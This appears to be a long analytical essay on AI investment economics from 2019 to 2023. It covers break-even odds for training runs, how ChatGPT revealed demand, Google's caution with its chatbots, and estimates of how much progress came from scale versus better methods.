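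A manager who underestimated language models in 2020 made the same mistake as people who had studied GPT-3 and whose only task was to predict the next few years. But the success of simple trend lines suggests that the manager would have done better to trust the scaling curves than his own intuition. None of these contests covered what a language model would earn, though, and a funder needed some estimate of that.

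### Break-even points

A funder who cannot estimate a project's chance of success can still calculate how high it would have to be for the project to break even. Andy Jones estimated that the whole GPT-3 project cost about $15 million, including staff. A training run 100 times larger would have cost about $500 million in compute, and experiments and salaries could bring the project to about $1 billion. In the next table, the payoff is the funder's own profit before subtracting the project's cost. The last column applies if the same money could double elsewhere over the same period.

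| Project cost | Payoff if it succeeds | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed if the money could double elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $100 million | 15% | 30% |
| $15 million | $1 billion | 1.5% | 3% |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 40% |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% | 2% |

A payoff of $1 billion was modest for the largest technology companies. Finnveden put Google's R&D at close to $30 billion a year, so a model that made this spending a few per cent more productive would have earned $1 billion in about a year. To reject the $15 million project on expected return, Google would have needed to be at least 97% to 98.5% sure that nothing worth $1 billion would come of it. Such confidence was hard to justify by early 2020, when the scaling curves had held across eight orders of magnitude of compute and GPT-2 could write coherent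 paragraphs. The weak point of this argument is the assumed payoff, because a company that expected to collect only $100 million would have needed at least a 15% chance of success.

The $1 billion project is much harder to judge. It had to offer at least a 5% chance of $20 billion in profit, more than half of what investors put into AI start-ups worldwide in 2019. Finnveden's projection implied that a hundredfold increase would probably fall short of the near-perfect scores on which he based his estimates of commercial use, but a reply to Jones's essay assumed a 70% chance that scaling would pay off. Running costs would not have been an obstacle. By Finnveden's formulas, the model would have been about 14 times as large as GPT-3. At proportional prices, it would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per word, compared with the 3 to 30 cents that freelance writers charged.

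Sensible people in 2020 could have put the chance of a $20 billion payoff from a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's at 1% or at 20%. The run would have been a bad bet at 1% and an excellent one at 20%. The size of the payoff was just as uncertain. So although the evidence strongly supported runs of GPT-3's size, funders had to use their own judgment about runs 100 times larger.

### The value of a small test

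The smaller project also gave information about the larger one. Suppose a company believes the $1 billion project has a 5% chance of returning $20 billion, so its expected return equals its cost. The company first spends $15 million on a training run of GPT-3's size. This test would look encouraging in 90% of cases where the large project would succeed and in 20% of cases where it would fail.

The test then looks encouraging 23.5% of the time, made up of 4.5% from projects that would succeed and 19% from those that would fail. After an encouraging result, the chance of success is 4.5/23.5, or about 19%. Going ahead is worth about $2.8 billion, which is 19% of $20 billion, minus the $1 billion cost. The company gets that opportunity 23.5% of the time, so the option is worth about $665 million, or $650 million after paying for the test. Without the test, the large project would be worth nothing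 on average.

With the test available, the whole plan breaks even when the large project's initial chance of success is about 1.2%, instead of 5%. A less informative test, with encouraging results for 60% of projects that would succeed and 40% of those that would fail, would lower the threshold only to about 3.5%. In both cases, a run of GPT-3's size could be worth paying for even if the model earned nothing.

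This argument is weaker once someone else has paid for the test. After May 2020 any company could read the GPT-3 paper, so repeating a run of that size would mainly have given its engineers practice. A training run also shows more about what a model can do than about how many people would pay for it, so even a successful test would have left much of the doubt about a $20 billion payoff unresolved.

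### Failed bets and easy excuses

A fair judgment of whether AI was underinvested has to count all the projects that looked equally promising at the time, but people who call it underinvested usually start from GPT-3 and ask why nobody else built it. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five cost at least as much as a large language model, and both met their developers' goals, but neither became a product that customers paid for. Most backers of self-driving cars lost money on a technology that many experts had expected sooner.

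How much these failures matter depends on the break-even success rate. At 1.5%, one project in 67 has to succeed. A funder who backed 67 projects at $15 million each would spend about $1 billion and recover it from a single success, so only a very long list of failures would make the small bet a poor one. At 5%, one project in 20 has to succeed, and 20 projects at $1 billion each would cost $20 billion. A few expensive failures in the same field are then strong evidence against another attempt, and only a handful of funders could afford enough attempts for the average to matter.

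Excusing every missed chance as unforeseeable is also a mistake. OpenAI bet on scale, and Baidu employees had been arguing for it since 2017. Nobody could have listed GPT-3's abilities beforehand, but a funder with a 1.5% threshold did not need such a list. Uncertainty about what a cheap experiment will show is often a reason to run it. Fischhoff warned against blaming people for surprises that poor information made inevitable. He also warned that people who underestimate how surprising the past was will find little reason to change how they think.

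### What low spending reveals

Economists sometimes infer a company's beliefs about returns from its spending, assuming that it invests until the last dollar just pays for itself. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply this method to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. From the spending expected in 2027, they calculate that these companies must be acting as if AI had made their AI businesses about 2.7 times as productive.

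The same reasoning would suggest that a company that declined to spend $15 million on a language model in 2019 put the chance of a $1 billion payoff below 1.5%. But the method assumes that companies choose correctly given their beliefs, so it cannot detect a mistake. It cannot distinguish a company that spent nothing because it never considered the idea from one that studied the idea and found it hopeless, or from one that believed in the technology but expected rivals to take the profit.

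The accounts of Google, DeepMind and Baidu describe scepticism about scale and a preference for other projects, but none describes a manager who estimated the chance that a large language model would pay off and then turned it down. This fits Nelson's later criticism of his own theory, since people cannot give a probability to something they have not imagined. Low spending before 2018 is therefore weak evidence of either good or bad judgment. By early 2020 the scaling laws were public and the largest companies could easily afford a training run of GPT-3's size, so failing to consider one looks like a mistake. But a company could have done the calculation carefully and still declined to spend $1 billion that year, so that decision does not look like a mistake.

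## How ChatGPT revealed demand

Before ChatGPT, the payoff was the hardest number to estimate when deciding whether to invest in a large language model, because nobody had sold one to the general public. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to everyone on 30 November 2022, gave the first large-scale evidence of demand. On one view, the models changed very little that month, but investors and managers learned how many people wanted to use them. If so, companies that spent little on language models before 2020 may have misjudged customer demand more than the technology.

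### Two years of modest sales

OpenAI originally planned to publish research papers, with no product and no business model, Sam Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. That changed with GPT-3, which OpenAI sold through an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. An engineering manager who joined OpenAI's product group in October 2020 wrote in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work* that the group was brand new at the time.

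| Date | Step | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens the GPT-3 API | Customers that OpenAI approved |
| June 2021 | GitHub, owned by Microsoft, previews Copilot, which suggests computer code | Invited programmers |
| November 2021 | OpenAI drops the waiting list for GPT-3 | Developers in supported countries |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, tuned to follow instructions, becomes the API's standard model | Developers |
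| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT | Developers, through related models |
| June 2022 | GitHub puts Copilot on general sale at $10 a month | Any programmer |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | OpenAI and a few partners |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | The public, free of charge |

GPT-3 sold modestly. OpenAI (2021) counted tens of thousands of developers on its platform, but most were experimenting. Altman told Stratechery that GPT-3 was doing fine but not great, and that copywriting was the only field where customers had built a real business on it. Jasper, which sold marketing text written with GPT-3, raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in October 2022.

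Copilot was the clearest sign of wider demand. GitHub reported about 400,000 subscribers in the first month of general sale. At $10 a month, that many paying customers would bring in $48 million a year, but new users got a 60-day free trial and some presumably left before paying.

OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million, the technology news site The Information later reported. That is more than Andy Jones's $15 million estimate for the whole GPT-3 project, but four years of revenue at that rate would total only about $112 million, before running costs. For two years after GPT-3, sales supported a manager who expected a payoff nearer $100 million than $1 billion.

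### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT in its launch post as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred. The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022.

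For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that it did not score substantially differently from earlier models on standard tests, but that it was easier to use and better at inferring what a person wanted. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist, said that the conversational data had turned out to have a big positive effect.

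The new elements were therefore the dialogue training and a free web page where anyone could type a question. Altman likewise said in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that ease of use matters a lot "even if the base capability was there before".

These statements compare ChatGPT with the models of early 2022, so they do not show that GPT-3 could have had the same success in 2020. The models also improved somewhat in the launch week. According to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, a new API model released alongside ChatGPT used full reinforcement learning from human feedback, unlike the version before it. The claim that the models' ability did not improve is roughly right for the months before the launch but wrong for the two years before it.

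### Surprise inside the company

OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT reached 1 million in five days. Altman told Stratechery that most of the staff had not wanted to launch with GPT-3.5, because they were used to GPT-4 and thought the older model would not impress anyone. He remembers expecting it to do well, but not nearly as well as it did.

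In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled misjudging demand for ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test it before its release, and that he saw the launch mainly as a way to get the computer systems ready for GPT-4. He added that people close to the details could see some signs of demand.

Schulman and Fedus were closer to those details, and both told Heaven that the private test had been encouraging. Even so, Fedus thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed. These people had the model, the test results and strong reasons to care, but still underestimated demand. It would be unfair to expect a manager at another company, without those advantages, to have predicted it in 2019.

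### Users, revenue and money

Estimates of ChatGPT's early growth vary by a factor of three. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January 2023. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports more than 30 million users after two months and about 5 million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* attributes the larger number to the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which counted visitors to the site, some of whom may never have opened an account. Even the smaller number means ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

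Revenue is better evidence of a payoff than popularity, because a free product can be popular without being a good business. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue had made a payoff of $1 billion plausible. The company began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. By October its revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year, according to The Information, or more than 40 times its total for 2022.

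Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI since 2019, reportedly committed another $10 billion in January 2023 and soon put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software. ChatGPT cannot be the whole reason for the deal, because Microsoft was already willing to pay for what the models could do before ChatGPT launched. The Wall Street Journal had reported advanced talks between the two companies in October 2022, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

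Other investors moved later. Stanford HAI's 2024 report counted $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, while total private AI investment fell. The largest technology companies' accounts show that their capital spending changed more slowly. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
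|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Microsoft | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Total | 151.0 | 141.2 | 219.2 |

The total fell in the year after ChatGPT and then rose by more than half. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, which it was building more slowly after the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence about AI spending. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a better measure, and it rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later. Companies first moved money within their budgets towards AI chips, then raised the budgets the following year.

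This supports the demand explanation, because the big buyers had known about scaling laws since 2020 but did not place orders of this size until customers appeared. However, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, in the middle of the change, and was much better than GPT-3.5. The spending figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's popularity from that of GPT-4's ability.

### Google's chatbots

Google developed much of the technology inside ChatGPT but did not anticipate the product, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Google had built its own chatbots well before ChatGPT.

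In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on public social media conversations. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% on the combined measure, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Across versions of Meena, accuracy at predicting the next token was very strongly correlated with how highly people rated the conversation.

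Google therefore had a measured link, missing from the scaling laws, between a model's loss and something a customer would value in ordinary conversation. Its managers could have used this link to estimate how much better a larger chatbot would be.

Google did not offer the public even a demonstration of Meena, citing the difficulty of ensuring safety and avoiding bias. It presented Meena's successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, close to the size of GPT-3. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA in an app with three tightly limited activities, including a conversation about dogs.

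Two of the chatbot's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, pressed Google to let outsiders use it and to build it into Google Assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly refused because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

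After ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders gave other reasons for the company's caution. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a company of Google's size had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready for a product. He also told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

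Arrow's argument about monopolists suggests a further motive, which executives had little reason to mention. Advertising, much of it on search, brought in about four-fifths of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answered questions directly might have replaced some of that income, whereas OpenAI had no such income to lose.

Google moved quickly once it had a rival. It announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. The quick launch shows that the model had not been what kept Google from releasing a chatbot, but the advertisement's error gave some support to those who had wanted to wait.

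Google is therefore a poor example of underinvestment in research. It had funded the Transformer, Meena and LaMDA, but chose not to test whether people wanted them.

### The price of finding out

Once the model exists, a chatbot trial costs little, perhaps $2 million to pay six people for a year. With a possible payoff of $1 billion, the trial breaks even at a 0.2% chance of success. Altman told Stratechery that developers had already been chatting with GPT-3 in the Playground, OpenAI's page for testing its models, simply because they found it interesting. Given that interest, it would be hard to justify an estimate as low as 0.2%.

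OpenAI's API rules made it hard for customers to run this trial themselves. Every application needed a review before it went live, and reviewers asked how open-ended it was. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an employee described open-ended chatbots as "a disallowed use case", though the written rules allowed rare exceptions. When the game designer Jason Rohrer built a friendly chatbot named Samantha on GPT-3, OpenAI told him to dilute it or shut it down, as NDTV reported, and then withdrew his access when he refused to add a monitoring tool.

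Altman has said that he is puzzled by the delay. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls that the model had been on the API for about ten months and that he had expected someone else to build a chat product with it. OpenAI's own rules probably explain part of the delay. On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, the company stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*.

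The same trial would have been much more expensive for Google, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion in market value has an expected cost of $100 million, fifty times the salaries. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since part of the fall in Google's share price in February 2023 reflected fear of Microsoft and the shares later recovered. But it still helps explain why a start-up ran the experiment first.

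This kind of neglect concerns products more than research. Altman has since called the gap between what models can do and what people have built with them a "product overhang", in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. Such an overhang could have existed in 2021 even if every laboratory had spent the right amount on training.

### Whether earlier models were good enough to sell

The counterargument is that models before 2022 were too unreliable for the public. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, an employee explained OpenAI's rules by listing the dangers of false medical information, discriminatory answers and encouragement of self-harm. A developer in the same thread had built an unfiltered general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3. It gave very good travel advice, but it told him that using a particular slur was not racist, and repeated this each time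 he rephrased the question.

The early commercial successes also fit this objection. They sold because users could check the output. A copywriter reads a draft before publishing it, and a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Copilot, so mistakes do little harm. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot even before the API, but had decided that the model was not good enough.

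ChatGPT was unreliable too. OpenAI admitted in the launch post that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and Schulman told Heaven that the team had worried most about it making things up. Millions of people used it anyway, so Google and others had set a higher standard for public products than the public did. Other attempts from the period suggest that a product still had to meet some standard.

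| Product | Model | Access | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, 2020 | GPT-3, not tuned for conversation | Approved developers | One strong market, copywriting |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | GPT-3 tuned on human preferences | Developers | Little public notice |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Meta's OPT-175B, trained further on conversations | Free web page, United States only | Flopped |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Meta's 120-billion-parameter model of scientific text | Free web page | Meta withdrew it after three days |
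| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 tuned on preferences and dialogue | Free web page | At least 30 million users in two months |

InstructGPT had much of ChatGPT's ability but lacked its public access, and it caused no sensation. BlenderBot 3 was as large as GPT-3 and open to anyone in the United States, but it failed. The companies and launches differed in other ways, so five cases cannot prove what caused success, but they suggest that it took both a well-tuned model and public access. A company that ran the cheap trial before its model was well tuned might have concluded that nobody wanted a chatbot.

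That makes early 2022 the most likely date at which a trial would have revealed the demand, or perhaps 2021 for a laboratory that had tuned its model sooner. Both dates are too late to show neglect before 2020. The best publicly available model in 2019 was GPT-2. AI Dungeon, a game built on it that improvises a story in reply to whatever the player types, reportedly attracted about 100,000 players in its first week that December. This was evidence that people enjoyed open-ended conversation with a program, but it pointed to a market for games, and an investor could not easily have inferred demand for an office assistant.

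## How much of the 2020 to 2023 gain came from scale and how much from new methods

ChatGPT's reception helps explain why companies raised their spending in 2023, but the models they were paying for were also far better than GPT-3. Spending more earlier could have produced those models sooner only to the extent that the improvement came from money rather than new methods.

### Effective compute

Researchers separate the contributions of scale and new methods using effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, and new methods cut the compute needed for any given result to a third, effective compute grows 30-fold. The new model should then do as well as one trained with the old methods on 30 times the original compute.

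Physical compute equals the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. A tenfold rise, for example, could come from spending five times as much while the price of compute halves. A bigger budget in 2018 could have supplied the extra money, but not the cheaper chips or the methods nobody had found yet.

Because these factors multiply, researchers compare them in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the example, compute accounts for 68% of the doublings of effective compute and methods for 32%. This does not mean that the old methods would have produced a model 68% as good.

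The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to reach an old result with new methods and count the compute saved. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that newer methods could match AlexNet's 2012 result with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved roughly every 15 months.

### A better model for the same budget

The clearest example in language models of a gain from new methods didn't require a new kind of network or more money. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. With compute fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, but their developers trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

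The DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They first trained each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum in between. Finally, they fitted all the results to a formula of the kind that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

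loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the floor. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *α* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28.

All three approaches implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which developers lower as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and took the results of shorter runs from partway through long ones, before the learning rate had come down. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

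The next table uses the formula to show where three large models of the time were losing performance. The last column is the loss above the floor *E*.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.312 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |

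By this formula, Gopher's extra 105 billion parameters reduced the avoidable loss by only 3% compared with GPT-3. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with the same compute as Gopher, had 19% less avoidable loss than Gopher.

Chinchilla's test results supported this. It scored 67.6% on MMLU's exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse on four. It averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, against Gopher's 54.4%. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it cost much less to run.

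DeepMind also changed the rule for updating parameters, the method of splitting text into tokens and the mix of training text, so the comparison was not perfectly clean. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at full size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, questions the narrow margins of error they reported for the formula. But the gain was large enough that these problems cast more doubt on its size than on whether it happened.

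According to the formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would have matched GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would have needed 240 GB of memory during training, which fits in a single DGX-2 server. Much of the difficulty of splitting GPT-3 across servers therefore arose because the model was too large for its training text. But the smaller model would have needed four times as much text, and getting it would have been a new difficulty.

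Google or OpenAI could also have paid for such experiments in 2020. The largest of the nine fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP per model, about 1% of GPT-3's compute, although the full set of 400 models cost much more than any one of them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may train a smaller model for much longer, because the savings from running it outweigh the extra training cost.

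### Halving every eight months

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the overall rate of progress statistically, since single examples cannot show it. The researchers gathered results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, including 25 models they tested themselves. About 230 had all the information they needed, including size, training data, date and a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

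Ho and colleagues started from the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues, but multiplied *N* (the number of parameters) and *D* (the amount of training text) by factors that grow exponentially with the date of publication, to represent better methods. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than the formula predicts for a 2016 model with the same *N* and *D*, they attribute the difference to progress between those years. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by predicting results they had left out. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those results.

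"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is about three times as fast as Moore's law. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, new methods gave a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grew about 22 billion-fold, and 58% of that growth, measured in logarithms, came from scale.

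Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in scores. They calculated how much the predicted score improves when each factor is added, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Scale, meaning larger models and more data, explained about 60% to 95% of the gains, depending on the models compared. It accounted for 59% of the gain from a 2012 network to one from 2016, and 93% of the gain from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

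Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no two models in the data differ by anything close to the 22,000-fold saving. They could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, and larger models and new methods often arrived together. The rate also depends on which earlier model is used as the standard. When they looked for later models that matched an earlier one, the compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's performance and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. Estimates based on test scores are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability, and its direct estimates of progress at a fixed compute budget range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

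Whitfill (2025) raised a deeper objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Scale and the quality of methods are not independent, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, gains from methods are attributed to data, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If a laboratory uses less data because its methods are better, the estimate is too high.

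Whitfill found some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. In controlled experiments that hold the methods fixed, the avoidable loss falls as about the 0.37 power of the data, but the exponent in their fit was 0.04. On a first pass, this suggests an overestimate of about ninefold, which would turn a halving every eight months into one every six years. But Whitfill cautioned that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the range of compute in their data, over which the rival scaling laws have similar slopes.

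### Gains that grow with compute

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by training old and new designs under the same conditions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain this way. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

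The baseline was an LSTM, a standard language network before the Transformer. Moving from it to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

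Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the gap between them widened with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. The loss above the floor was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

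They extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for notable models in 2023, and estimated where the total gain came from.

| Change | Saving in compute at the 2023 level |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer that divides compute as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352 times |
| From that division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

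The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both are worth more at larger scale. Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and data becomes more valuable because the older advice puts too large a share into parameters, and that error grows with the budget. The total implies that methods made compute about 2.1 times as productive each year, compared with the 2.8 times that Ho and colleagues found. At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every 11 months, which is within their confidence interval and far shorter than the six years implied by Whitfill's first pass.

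This estimate is weakest in how far it extrapolates, since the experiments took only three days on eight V100s. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines anchored to the experimental results. Researchers have also spent many years tuning Transformers at large scale and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each of these variations.

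If Gundlach and colleagues are right, any split of progress between methods and money is partly arbitrary. Only developers with enough compute get the Transformer's 352-fold saving, and much of the value of that compute comes from the Transformer. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of new methods may have produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over the same period.

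LSTMs improve more slowly with added compute than Transformers do, which weakens the case for much larger training runs before 2017. Halving an LSTM's avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute (a scaling exponent of 0.067), while halving a Transformer's takes about 1,700 times as much. But the same result strengthens the case for larger experiments after 2017, because small tests understated what the Transformer could do. A laboratory that compared designs only at small scale could have dismissed a method that, at larger scale, matched the gain from hundreds of times more compute.

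### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The same accounting applies to the models at either end of the period, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI database, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. With that figure rounded to 2 × 10^25, physical compute rose about 64-fold in the 34 months between the two releases. The following table adds the rate of algorithmic progress found by Ho and colleagues, with the ends of their confidence interval.

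| Compute needed halves every | Gain from methods in 34 months | Growth in effective compute | Scale's share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 110 times | 7,100 times | 47% |
| 8 months | 19 times | 1,200 times | 59% |
| 14 months | 5 times | 340 times | 71% |

Scale therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain, with a plausible range from slightly under half to about 70%. The estimate of GPT-4's compute adds uncertainty. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, and an error that large in GPT-4's compute would move the 60% figure to as low as 51% or as high as 64%.

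The 34 months may also be too long, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and could not have used pre-training methods invented later. Counting only the 27 months from the GPT-3 paper to that date gives a roughly 10-fold gain from methods and raises scale's share to 64%.

An average rate since 2012 may not suit this pair of models either. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the Transformer, which GPT-3 already used, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 was better. Dividing compute as Chinchilla did gave a gain of three to four times for models of GPT-3's and Gopher's size. A mixture of experts, which GPT-4 is only rumoured to use, might add a factor of two, and better data up to three. Multiplied together, these gains range from six times without better data to 24 times with it. Scale's share would then be between 57% and 70%, close to the first estimate.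 The 24 is probably too high, since the experiments showed that improvements used together gain less than the product of their separate gains.

Most of the growth in physical compute came from higher spending. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, 25 times Epoch AI's figure of $2 million for GPT-3. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would then come from cheaper compute. This division is rough, but 2.6 is within the range of 1.7 to 5 implied by Carey's range for falling prices over the same period. On a log scale, about 45% of the increase in effective compute came from spending, 13% from cheaper compute and 41% from methods.

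Spending GPT-4's $50 million two years earlier, in 2020, would have bought about 25 times GPT-3's compute, or 40% of GPT-4's. Without the later methods, the resulting model's effective compute would have been only about one-fiftieth of GPT-4's. It would have been a large step beyond GPT-3 but well short of GPT-4.

### Gains that loss does not measure

These calculations cover only how well a model predicts text. They leave out post-training, the further training after the main run that makes a model more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied post-training to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT and measured the effect.

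OpenAI trained the model on sample answers and on rankings of competing answers, as it later did with ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the sample answers for some 13,000 prompts and the rankings for some 33,000. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. It then adjusted the first model to score well with the second, with a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

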